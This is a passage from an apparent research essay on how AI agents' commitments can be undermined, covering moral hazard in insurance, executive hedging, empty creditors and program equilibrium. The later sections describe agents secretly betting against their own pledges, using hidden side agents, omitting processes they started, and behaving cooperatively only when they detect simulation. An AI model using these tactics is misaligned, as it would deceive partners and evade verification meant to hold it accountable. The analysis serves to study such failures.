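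High effort can survive in other cases, but it needs what Bisin and Guaitoli call latent contracts, which are offers that nobody normally takes up. If a newcomer sold extra cover, its customers could combine it with a latent contract and stop making an effort. The newcomer would lose money, so it stays out, and the established firms earn lasting profits. Attar and Chassagnon (2006), in *On moral hazard and nonexclusive contracts*, later found a counterexample to part of this account and proposed a different description of the equilibria with high effort. The exact conditions under which high effort survives are therefore less settled than the finding that it can fail.

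The problem can persist even when sellers can see what a customer already holds. Kahn and Mookherjee (1998), in *Competition and Incentives with Nonexclusive Contracts*, study customers who negotiate with one firm after another. According to Bisin and Guaitoli's comparison of the two models, the firms in this one can see a customer's contracts but cannot make their own terms depend on them. Prices are fair and firms make no excess profit, but competition can still reduce effort, and customers may get less cover than they would under exclusive contracts. Inspecting a customer's existing contracts does not stop the customer from signing more later. Similarly, auditing an agent's accounts on the day of an agreement does not stop the agent from hedging afterwards.

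Repaying earlier lenders first doesn't help much either. *Sequential Banking* (Bizer and DeMarzo, 1992) models loans in which earlier lenders have priority, but each new loan still makes the borrower less likely to repay the earlier ones because it weakens the borrower's incentives. Lenders charge for this risk in advance. Borrowers pay higher interest rates, take on more debt and default more often than they would if they could commit to a single bank. Like the manager who owns the whole firm, the borrower bears part of the cost of being free to sign further contracts.

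Bisin and Guaitoli prove that a planner who sees neither effort nor side trades cannot find an outcome that both customers and insurers prefer to the existing one. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2020), in *The Social Costs of Side Trading*, find a similar limit when customers hide their riskiness rather than their effort. In general, no arrangement can withstand side trading and still be as efficient as the available information allows. Bisin and colleagues study the natural alternative, in which shareholders pay to inspect the manager's trades.

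### Would an AI agent want to get rid of risk?

For a risk-neutral agent, a is 0, so aσ² is also 0. Because φ always exceeds this, the model predicts no trade. As a approaches zero, demand for even an exclusive swap disappears, and the shareholders can give the agent the whole firm and get full effort. If AI agents maximise only their average payoffs, and the people selling hedges are competent, this kind of collapse will not occur.

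It will not occur without noise either. Under a perfect judge, even a very timid agent that keeps its word has nothing to insure.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured language models' risk attitudes by offering them a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, then finding the sure amount at which each model switched. On their scale, a risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers suspect that newer models are simply more likely to calculate the expected value and choose the larger number.

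The models were less neutral at higher stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth an average of $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average in exchange for certainty. That discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The discount corresponds to the cost of risk in the manager's calculation. Roughly, an agent with an exposure like one of these gambles would sell it if the effort the exposure induced were worth less to the agent than the discount.

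But no single value of a fits these answers. An agent that gave up 5% on the $10 gamble and had the same a at $10 million would accept barely more than $5 million, the worst outcome, in place of the gamble. The formulas can still describe what happens at a particular stake, but a value of a measured on small bets can't be applied to large bonds.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that many of the 54 models they tested treated small lotteries as arithmetic problems, and clear differences appeared only at stakes of $1,000 or more. Among the 29 models coherent enough to analyse, a model's answers to a psychological questionnaire predicted how risky its advice was when people described real dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, but its lottery choices did not. An agent may act as if it were risk-neutral when it sees a hedge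 as a pricing exercise, but not when it sees the hedge as protecting its owner from a bad outcome. Neither team tested whether a model would buy a hedge on its own commitment.

### Budgets, instructions and cautious owners

An agent that cares only about average money can still behave as if it were risk-averse, for example when its budget is tight. Suppose losing its bond of 3 would leave one of the retailers' agents without the funds to take its next job, worth 5. A mistaken penalty would then cost it 8. At the false-alarm rate of 6.7% that Hua and colleagues measured, the expected loss is about 0.54, so the agent would pay up to that much for insurance with a fair price of 0.2. Mikaelson and colleagues found a related pattern in realistic scenarios. The models they tested avoided risk when a poor result would trigger a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of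 a bank, and rewording the question hardly changed the models' answers. Telling an agent that it will be shut down if its balance falls below some level might well have the same effect.

Instructions can also have the opposite effect. When a scenario didn't specify how much a bad result mattered, the models' choices shifted easily. In some cases, including one about agricultural policy, most of the shift came from adding a sentence telling the model to maximise a particular quantity. An owner could therefore change how readily an agent hedges by adding one sentence that the partner would probably never see.

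The owner's dislike of risk also matters. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) starts from the intuition that an agent acting for a risk-averse person should be risk-averse too, but leaves open whether that is right. When models chose for a person instead of themselves, Claude Opus 5's switching point fell from 9.10 to 7.98 and Kimi K3's from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not move. An owner with a risk-neutral agent can also buy the hedge directly. The relevant *a* is then the owner's, and the hedge gives the owner less reason to make sure the agent keeps its word.

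Large owners should care less about this risk than small ones. A single honest agent loses 0.2 on average to mistaken penalties, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. For an owner with a thousand honest agents, the standard deviation of the average loss per agent is only about 0.02 if the mistakes are independent, which leaves hardly any risk to hedge. But if one faulty update causes all the agents to be penalised at once, owning many of them does not reduce the risk, and even a large owner may want to hedge.

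### When dealers overpay

Çelen and Özertürk's dealers never make mistakes. If they did, a risk-neutral agent could want to hedge after all. Suppose a dealer buys the manager's shares at the price they would be worth if he went on working as before, which is δ + φs for the whole firm. He will sell everything as long as the price exceeds

δ + (s/2)(φ − aσ²),

and with a = 0 this threshold is δ + φs/2, halfway between the value with no effort and the price the dealer is offering. Take a risk-neutral manager with two thirds of the firm and, as before, γ = 1. By selling out and stopping work he gains 2/9. The dealer loses 4/9, and the shareholders lose 2/9 on the third of the firm they still own.

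This can happen even if the dealer is only partly naive. A dealer who thinks the manager will keep working with probability p will pay up to δ + pφs, and a risk-neutral manager sells once p is above one half. At a = 0.5, any p above one quarter is enough, and at a = 2 he sells even to a dealer who expects no effort. The less risk-averse an agent is, the more dealers have to overestimate the chance that it will keep working before it will hedge. In a new market for claims on AI agents' conduct, dealers would have few past cases to price from, so errors that large seem possible at first. But a dealer who keeps losing 4/9 on such trades will either learn to price them or go out of business.

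## Evidence from executives and lenders who hedge

Executives and lenders have been able to hedge their commitments since the 1990s, and researchers have measured part of what they did. Because they are people and firms, their behaviour is evidence about AI agents only by analogy. But they had real money at stake, and some of their behaviour differs from what the models predict.

### How an executive sells the risk and keeps the shares

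In 1994 Bankers Trust arranged an equity swap, the kind of trade in Çelen and Özertürk's model, for Lorne Weil, chief executive of the betting-technology company Autotote. Weil placed 500,000 shares, worth $13.4 million, with the bank. For five years the bank would collect any rise in their price, bear any fall, and pay him interest instead. The stated purpose was to diversify his investments. According to *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2009), Autotote's share price then fell by 20%. The swap spared Weil a loss of about $2.7 million. An insider who makes such a swap keeps the shares' votes but has no financial reason to care about their price.

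A 1997 tax law treated swaps as sales and taxed them immediately, so most insiders turned to other hedges, at first mainly the zero-cost collar. In a collar, the executive gets the right to sell shares at a floor price in exchange for giving up any gain above a ceiling. With the median terms Bettis and colleagues found, shares worth $100 would have a floor of $90 and a ceiling of $141. If the price drops to $60, the executive still has $90, and if it rises to $200, he has only $141. Between the floor and the ceiling, he gains and loses like any other shareholder, so a collar leaves some of the incentive in place.

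Insiders also used prepaid forwards and exchange funds. A prepaid forward resembles a collar but pays out most of the shares' value in cash at the start. In an exchange fund, insiders from many companies pool their shares.

### What the reported hedges show

Insiders at US companies report such trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Weil's swap was the only one reported in 1994. Bisin and colleagues give counts of 15 in 1996, 39 in 1997 and 35 in 1998.

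*Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) studied these early cases, including 85 collars at 65 firms. Most of the hedgers were high-ranking insiders, and the hedges reduced their effective ownership by about 25% on average. Afterwards, the firms' share prices did not fall significantly compared with those of similar firms.

The 2009 paper has far more data, covering 2,010 hedges by 1,181 insiders at 911 firms between 1996 and 2006. "Insiders" here include directors and outside investors who own more than 10% of a firm, and these outside investors made 58% of the swaps. In a year when they hedged, insiders covered an average of 31% of their holdings when they used collars, 28% with forwards, 33% with swaps and 9% with exchange funds.

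These shares fit poorly with the model of Çelen and Özertürk, in which a manager who can visit several dealers sells either everything or nothing. Boards may tolerate a partial hedge but not a complete one, or the filings may show only part of what each insider did. The model also predicts more hedging where luck has a larger effect on a firm's value. Bettis and colleagues expected this too but generally did not find it. Only collars showed some sign of being more common at firms with volatile share prices.

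In the year after an insider used a collar, the firm's shares did 22% worse than those of a firm of similar size in the same industry. Shares did 8% worse after a forward and 11% better after an exchange fund. Part of the gap for collars probably comes from insiders reducing their stakes in general, because the gap shrinks to 8% when the comparison is with firms whose insiders had openly sold a similar amount of stock. Firms whose insiders used collars or forwards were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to restate their earnings later.

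The insiders may have hedged before the falls because they saw trouble coming, or the hedge may have left them with less reason to prevent it. The published version, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015), favours the first explanation for collars and forwards, and diversification for exchange funds. Exchange funds can take months to set up, which makes them hard to time, and no fall followed them. But they covered only 9% of an insider's holdings, so they would also have done little damage to incentives. To a partner, a hedge could therefore be a warning of a breach or a cause of one, and share prices alone cannot show which.

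### Why reported hedges cannot show the size of hidden ones

The rise from 15 reported hedges to 39 in one year could reflect more hedging or just more reporting. For years insiders disagreed about whether they had to report these trades. Those who reported them often described them in footnotes to a second table, which data services distributed less widely than the table of ordinary sales.

The number of hedges researchers found also depended heavily on how they searched. Until June 2003, insiders could file on paper. One team that searched the electronic filings by keyword found 74 prepaid forwards for the years 1996 to 2002. Bettis and colleagues found 444 for the same years, because their data came from people who had read the filings.

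Even a perfect search of the filings would find only reported hedges. Çelen and Özertürk cite a 1997 *Wall Street Journal* article which reported that disclosure fell far below the actual level of hedging. The filings therefore give only a minimum for the number of hedges. The reported hedges may also be unrepresentative, since an executive who wants to escape an incentive has more reason to hide the trade than one who wants to diversify. If so, the average hedge of about 30% and the share-price falls are weak evidence about unreported hedges.

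### Lenders who gain from a default

Executives hedge commitments they have made, whereas a lender can hedge a borrower's promise to repay, which is a commitment it has received. The lender buys a credit default swap (CDS), which is in effect insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and if the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the debt's face value and what it is then worth.

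In 2008 the legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black warned about "empty creditors", lenders who have insured themselves against default but keep their say over what happens to a borrower in trouble. In the US, this insurance, called a credit default swap, pays out if the borrower files for bankruptcy, but normally not if the lenders agree out of court to accept less than they are owed. An insured lender may therefore refuse a rescue that it would otherwise have accepted.

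Bolton and Oehmke (2011), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, show that the same insurance can also help borrowers. In their model, a firm cannot bind itself to repay, because it can hide its cash, claim to be short of it and bargain the debt down. An insured lender loses less if the firm goes bankrupt, so it will not settle for so little. The firm then has less to gain from bluffing, which makes its promise to repay more credible.

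A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose a firm needs 5 for a project and promises to repay 10. When the debt falls due, the firm refuses to pay in full and makes the lender a final offer. If the lender refuses, the firm goes bankrupt and the lender recovers 4. If the firm survives, it can pay either 9 or 6, with equal probability, and both sides know which amount before they bargain.

| Lender's claim on bankruptcy | Lowest offer it accepts | Lender's average return, after a fair premium | Average total for lender and firm |
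|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A lender without insurance expects to get back only 4, so it does not lend the 5, and the project never starts. An insurance claim of 2 solves this problem. The firm can always afford to offer 6, so bankruptcy never happens and a fair premium is zero. With a claim of 5, the lender holds out for 9, and half the time the firm cannot pay it and goes bankrupt. The premium is then 2.5, but the lender still ends up 0.5 better off than with the smaller claim. The firm loses the 1.5 it would have kept.

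Bolton and Oehmke prove that, in their model, lenders who choose their own level of cover generally buy too much, even when sellers price it correctly. The lenders weigh their own gains and losses but ignore what the borrower loses in an avoidable bankruptcy.

The retailers' agents could face the same problem. Suppose one agent's sales figures arrive late. Its partner can accept them, which is now worth 2, or declare a breach and get nothing. If the partner also holds a claim that pays 3 on a breach, it will declare the breach. If the first agent had known about the claim, it would have had a strong reason to send the figures on time. Like Schelling's pooled strike funds, the hedge makes a threat more credible and leniency less likely.

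### Whether insured lenders block rescues

Empty creditors appear to have caused several well-known bankruptcies. Bolton and Oehmke list those of the energy company Mirant in 2003 and General Motors in 2009, among others. They also describe the trucking company YRC, which reached a deal with its lenders only after a union threatened to protest outside the offices of hedge funds that were allegedly holding out for payments on their credit default swaps.

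Such cases do not show what would have happened without the insurance. In *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel (2016) checked five famous cases, including General Motors and the amusement-park company Six Flags, against a statistical model of which firms go bankrupt. The model put the probability of bankruptcy above 50% in four of them, in line with the firms' finances.

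Larger samples give mixed results. Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014) found in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?* that firms became more likely to go bankrupt or be downgraded once CDS on their debt began to trade. However, Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Micro-Data* that CDS trading may begin because a firm is already becoming riskier.

In *Do Empty Creditors Matter?*, Danis (2013) studied troubled firms that asked their bondholders to exchange old debt for something worth less. On average, 54% of bondholders took part, and Danis estimates that participation was 29% lower when CDS traded on the firm's debt. The 2017 version, which covers US offers from 2006 to 2011, also uses an April 2009 rule change as a natural experiment. The change formally ruled out CDS payments after out-of-court deals, which should have made insured lenders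 more reluctant to accept such deals.

Bedendo and colleagues asked whether this reluctance leads to more bankruptcies. They studied 163 defaults by US companies between January 2007 and June 2011, 69 of which involved firms with CDS. Among the firms with CDS, 61% went bankrupt instead of reaching an out-of-court deal, compared with 60% of the others. After adjusting for debts and other differences, they estimated that CDS raised the probability of bankruptcy from 54% to 65%, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because the standard error suggests that the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of about 25 percentage points.

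They did find that, other things being equal, lenders recovered more from out-of-court deals at firms where empty creditors were more likely. This fits Bolton and Oehmke's argument that insurance strengthens a lender's bargaining position. It may also explain how participation can fall without a clear rise in bankruptcies, since firms can pay reluctant lenders more. Narayanan and Uzmanoglu (2018) found that firms also got around the problem by directing their offers at junior bondholders, who are more willing to accept, and so reduced their debts and avoided bankruptcy.

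A weakness of all these studies is that their data show whether a firm has CDS but not who holds them. Caglio, Darst and Parolin (2018), in *Half-full or Half-empty?*, avoided this by matching the actual CDS positions of large US banks to the banks' loans. They found no harm to borrowers, even where a bank had bought more insurance than it had lent. Borrowers whose loans the banks insured were slightly less likely to default, apparently because banks tend to insure loans to safe firms. Caglio and colleagues conclude that these banks are not empty creditors but warn that other financial firms may be.

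Degryse and colleagues also had data on actual positions, but reached a different conclusion about Germany. Before 2012, German law made it almost impossible to restructure a company's debts without bankruptcy, so in practice CDS on German firms paid out only on bankruptcy. A reform that year made restructuring possible, and because the CDS contracts covered it, insured lenders no longer needed a bankruptcy to collect. The estimated probability of default for firms with CDS then fell by up to 2 percentage points relative to similar German firms without CDS. The fall was larger where lenders had hedged more of their exposure.

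These probabilities are the banks' own estimates rather than actual defaults, but their link to the size of the hedge is hard to explain without empty creditors. The effect appeared only at financially risky firms, so if US banks mostly insure loans to safe firms, both results could be right.

Lenders may also buy insurance because they expect powerful shareholders to bargain hard in a renegotiation. Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi (2018), in *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors*, found that more CDS are written on firms with such shareholders, and that CDS raise those firms' bankruptcy risk.

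The seller of a CDS has the opposite interest, because it must pay if the borrower defaults. Danis and Gamba study sellers who step in to prevent a default. For example, funds that had sold protection on the paper company Norske Skog provided it with financing. So a hedge can also give an outsider a reason to prevent the agreement from failing, if the seller learns of the trouble in time and can act.

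### From executives and banks to software agents

The secrecy of executives' hedges is the feature most directly relevant to AI agents. Collars and forwards are private contracts between an insider and a bank, and outsiders learned about them only from filings that were incomplete and hard to search. An AI agent's side bets would probably be at least as hard for a partner to discover, especially where nobody has to file anything.

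Like executives, AI agents would also have many ways to hedge. When the 1997 tax law made swaps unattractive, insiders moved to collars, and by 2000 prepaid forwards had overtaken collars. An agent that searches for counterparties automatically could switch between markets much faster, so a partner who watches only one market would learn little.

Other features of the human cases have no obvious equivalent among AI agents. An executive has a name and a career, and banks lend to the same kinds of customers for decades. Caglio and colleagues interpret their findings with a model in which repeat lending and reputation lead banks to use CDS efficiently. An AI agent has no career, and its owner can replace it with another under a new name. Bisin and colleagues note that shareholders who discover an executive's hedge can sue for breach of duty and recover at least what the executive gained from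 it. A court can hold an AI agent's owner responsible too, but only if the agent's partner can find out who the owner is.

The human evidence may understate the danger of hedging by anonymous agents and overstate it for agents with large, well-known owners, who are as easy to sue as a bank.

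## Commitments made by showing source code

Bonds, shareholdings and debts change only what each action costs, but a program can fix the action itself. An owner can hand the decision to a program and let the partner's program read its code before either program acts. Game theorists have worked out in detail when this leads to cooperation. Their models contain no bets with outsiders, but adding one takes only a little arithmetic.

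### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's version of a game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs the programs, each of which can read the text of the others and outputs an action. The players receive the original game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own program.

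In the retailers' game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 and leaves its partner with 0. Suppose that both owners submit this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. An owner who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and the most it can then get is 1, by defecting too. Neither owner can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable in a game that the agents play only once, with no bond and no judge. The payoff of 5 is out of reach because the partner's program cooperates only with a program that will cooperate as well. (Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.)

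Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff an equilibrium can produce. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it down to. If strategies that the players could follow independently of each other give every player at least its threat point, some program equilibrium produces the same payoffs. The proof uses a longer version of the exact-copy program, which plays its part in the agreed outcome if all the texts match and punishes any single player whose text differs.

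The threat point in the retailers' game is 1, since an agent can guarantee itself that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which gives each owner 3, passes the test, but so do some very unequal deals. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes one program that always cooperates and another that cooperates 60% of the time. With the retailers' payoffs, the first owner would average 1.8 and the second 3.8. The second program could cooperate as little as a third of the time before the first owner's average fell to 1, the amount defecting guarantees.

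### Cooperation without identical text

The exact-copy program is brittle. If one owner's text contains an extra space, both programs defect and each owner gets 1. The same happens if one owner writes "if the texts are identical, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Owners can agree on a text beforehand, but Oesterheld points out in the interview that this is hard when people write complicated programs independently and at different times. Two companies that update their agents weekly would have to keep the relevant code identical each time.

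*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. The proof system can show from the programs' code that if P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

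A practical program has to stop searching at some point, but Andrew Critch later showed that the method still works if the programs consider long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put the theory of such limited programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Proving anything about a typical AI agent is harder. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large neural network.

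### Running the partner's program instead of reading it

A program can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. The obvious version, which runs the other program and copies its action, never finishes when it meets another of its kind, because each keeps starting the other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small random element:

> With a small probability ε, cooperate at once. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.

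Suppose that both retailers submit this program with ε set to 0.1. The first agent's program cooperates immediately one time in ten. Otherwise it simulates the second agent's program, which does the same in turn, either cooperating immediately or simulating the first. The chance that the chain goes beyond n levels is 0.9 to the power n, which is about 0.5% for 50 levels and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average chain has nine simulations. The chain ends only when a program in it cooperates immediately, and each level above then copies that cooperation, up to the real action. The second agent's program goes through the same process, so both agents always cooperate.

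Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program plays out the earlier rounds in simulation, so it works even if the agents interact only once.

Against this program, an agent that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4. Occasional defection is harder to deter, because a program that acts at random may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real run. With the retailers' payoffs, no such program averages more than 3 as long as ε is at most one third. (In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the limit is two thirds, because a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.) A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but lengthens the chain of simulations, to an average of 99 when ε is 0.01.

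The 2022 note also proves that this program and several proof-based ones all cooperate with each other, given a minor condition on how strict the most cautious one is. Two owners who had never spoken could therefore choose different programs from this group and still get 3 each. The exact-copy program and any program in this group defect against each other.

### Groups of three or more

Simulation gets harder with more than two agents. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more. With ε at 0.1, Cooper and colleagues' formula gives at most a one-in-nine chance that the process ever ends.

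They fix this by having each program first draw at random how many levels deep it will go. It then runs the other programs on a shortened list of random numbers, which puts them at earlier levels, so the process always ends. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's for the case where all the programs can read the same random numbers. Simulation can then sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every player strictly above its threat point, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices.

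Without shared random numbers, some agreements are unstable. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector. If one pirate submits a program that defects three quarters of the time, the other two each independently detect this in simulation at most three quarters of the time, so often only one hires a lawyer. The defector then averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others punish by defecting instead. Both figures exceed the 10 it would get by cooperating, so cooperation by all three is not stable.

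Shared random numbers would solve the problem by letting the other two pirates react together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without them, programs relying only on simulation cannot sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows. The lack of shared random numbers makes no difference in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The pirates' game is different because the effect of one lawyer depends on whether there is a second.

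### A hidden bet on mutual defection

A side bet can undermine a bond at any time until the agent acts. With a program, a side bet can only matter until the owner submits the code, because outside payments don't change what the submitted code does. Checking an agent's accounts on the day of an agreement therefore does little to protect a bond, since the agent can hedge the next day. The same check would be far more useful on the day the owner submits a program, provided that the owner cannot replace the program later.

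Suppose one retailer secretly buys a claim before that day for a total of 0.5. The claim pays 3 if both agents defect. If the retailer's partner submits the exact-copy program, the payoffs are as follows.

| What the first owner does | Its own payoff | Its partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buys no claim and submits the exact-copy program | 3 | 3 |
| Buys the claim and submits the exact-copy program | 2.5 | 3 |
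| Buys the claim and submits a program that always defects | 3.5 | 1 |

If the claim costs less than 1, the owner does better by buying it and defecting than by cooperating without it. The partner's program finds that the texts differ and defects as well, so the partner gets 1, whereas a partner who trusts a secretly hedged bond gets nothing. Readable code protects the partner from betrayal but does not preserve cooperation, which would have given the partner another 2. The partner can see that the other program always defects, but cannot tell from the code why the owner chose it.

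The bet has to be larger than a hedge on a bond. Moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lowers the owner's payoff by 2, so the bet must net more than 2 after its price is subtracted. The hedge on a bond of 3 had to net only a little over 1. At a price of 0.1 per unit of payout, the bet must pay out about 2.22, compared with 1.11 for the hedge.

Sellers have the same reasons for caution as before, and they can also read the owner's program if it has already been published. A seller who sees that the program always defects can charge the full 3. So the owner has to buy before it shows its code, either from someone who misjudges its plans or from someone who wants the agreement to fail. The rival retailer that gains 2 from a failed exchange could profitably pay a bonded agent to defect, but here it would have to hand over its entire gain just to make the owner indifferent.

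A bet on betrayal itself is even less useful against some programs. Such a bet pays only if the owner's agent defects while its partner cooperates. That never happens against the exact-copy program or the proof-based one, so a bet of any size is worthless.

Oesterheld's simulating program is more exposed. Suppose an agent's owner holds a claim that pays 3 if the agent defects alone, and the agent's program cooperates at random 70% of the time. A partner whose ε is 0.1 will cooperate 73% of the time, and in about 22% of cases it will cooperate while the owner's agent defects. The owner averages 3.37 before paying for the claim, compared with 2.71 without the claim and 3 from cooperating. The plan is profitable if the claim costs less than about 0.37, but a fair price would be 0.66. The partner's average falls to about 2.56. Running the other program several times would catch more of these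 defections, but simulations would multiply again unless the programs control each other's depth, as in Cooper and colleagues' design.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, describes entering a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, where programs could read each other's code and people could bet on which program would win. Each entrant could submit up to three programs. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit programs that cooperated with one chosen program and defected against everyone else's, and then to bet on the chosen one. He doesn't mention anyone doing this, but the market gave entrants a reason to write different programs from those they would have written without it.

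### A pledge kept in code and emptied elsewhere

An owner can also submit a program that cooperates exactly as promised and use another agent to undo the benefit to the partner. Suppose two owners share a pool of 100 units of computing time. Each submits a program that draws at most 50 units if the other program has the same limit. The partner's program reads the first owner's code and confirms that it can never draw more than 50. But the first owner has another agent outside the agreement that draws 30 more. The first owner ends up with 80 units, leaving 20 for the partner, who expected 50.

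Both programs have worked as designed. The partner's program checked the code it received, and that code kept to its limit, but the second agent's code was never part of the game. Similarly, a retailer's agent could send its true sales figures on time while the owner's pricing agent changes every price the next morning, leaving the figures of little use.

This needs no side bet, but a bet can give the owner a motive, for example by paying the owner if its partner runs short of computing time. The owner can place such a bet even after submitting the program, because the program no longer has to change. That makes the check on the day of submission much less reassuring.

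The survey *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns of hidden changes to an agent's surroundings and adds that an agent might fail to mention processes it started earlier that now run separately from it. It argues that requiring agents to hide nothing relevant would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

A pledge covering all of the owner's agents would be better in theory, but a program can limit only the draws that pass through it. Someone would also have to identify the owner's agents, as with Chen's combined insurance charges.

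### What the guarantee rests on

Tennenholtz can assume that the code a partner reads is the code that runs, because a single computer holds and runs both programs. But companies often run agents on their own machines. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several difficulties with program equilibrium, including that a partner may be unable to inspect all of the code and that somebody may modify it after the inspection. Owners may also refuse to show it. Oesterheld notes in the interview that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because they don't want competitors to know how they work.

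Partners also have to understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 short programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled all the names. Models did worse on programs that act at random, and the bettor described above used randomness to exploit Oesterheld's program. Newer models can probably read such programs better, but an agent built on a language model consists mostly of billions of numerical weights, and reading those is a different task from following a short script.

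Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for each other to read. Agents told to deceive when it would help wrote programs with feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

Simulating an agent removes the need to understand its code, but only if the simulated agent behaves like the real one. An agent that could recognise a simulation would cooperate there and defect in the real interaction. In Cooper and colleagues' design, the simulated programs cannot tell that they are being simulated, because they receive the same kind of input as a program whose action counts. Giving a simulated AI agent a convincing copy of its email, accounts and web access would be much harder.

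Partial information about the other program can still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. An agent might form such a belief from knowing that its partner belongs to the same model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, better information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. But this information doesn't cover the other program owner's bets.

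Those bets matter because program equilibrium also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. With its claim on mutual defection, the first retailer gets 4 when both agents defect, ignoring the claim's price. It can secure at least 4 by defecting, so its threat point rises from 1 to 4. Tennenholtz's theorem still holds for the true payoffs, but it now rules out mutual cooperation, which would give the retailer only 3. A partner who relies on the original payoffs will wrongly expect mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium.

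Unequal deals are still possible if the partner learns of the bet. If the partner's program always cooperates and the bettor's cooperates 40% of the time, the bettor averages 4.2 and the partner 1.2, so each is slightly better off than under mutual defection. A bettor who reveals its bet could use it to demand such a deal, much as Schelling's buyer used his wager to hold down the price of a house. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that earlier work on program equilibrium neglected private information, and they design programs that reveal it if their partners do the same.

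The models also treat the game as the whole interaction. They leave out the owner's other agents, so they cannot capture the emptied pledge, and they leave out future dealings, which could help keep an owner honest. DiGiovanni acknowledges this limit in his bargaining model, where only two agents interact at a time and reputation therefore plays no explicit role. Tennenholtz's players also cannot make binding payments to each other, and such payments, even when visible to everyone, can change which actions are stable.

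## When players can sign side contracts with each other

Suppose each player can promise, before acting, to pay the other an amount that depends on what both of them do. Everyone sees the promises, and a court or a blockchain enforces them. These promises can make cooperation possible, but they can also prevent cooperation that would have happened without them.

### Paying the other side to cooperate

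*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts with a case in which promises help. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets −2. Each player then promises to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates.

| One player's choice | Its payoff if the partner cooperates | Its payoff if the partner defects |
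|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no promises | 0 | −2 |
| Defect, no promises | 1 | −1 |
| Cooperate, with promises | 0 | −1 |
| Defect, with promises | 0 | −1 |

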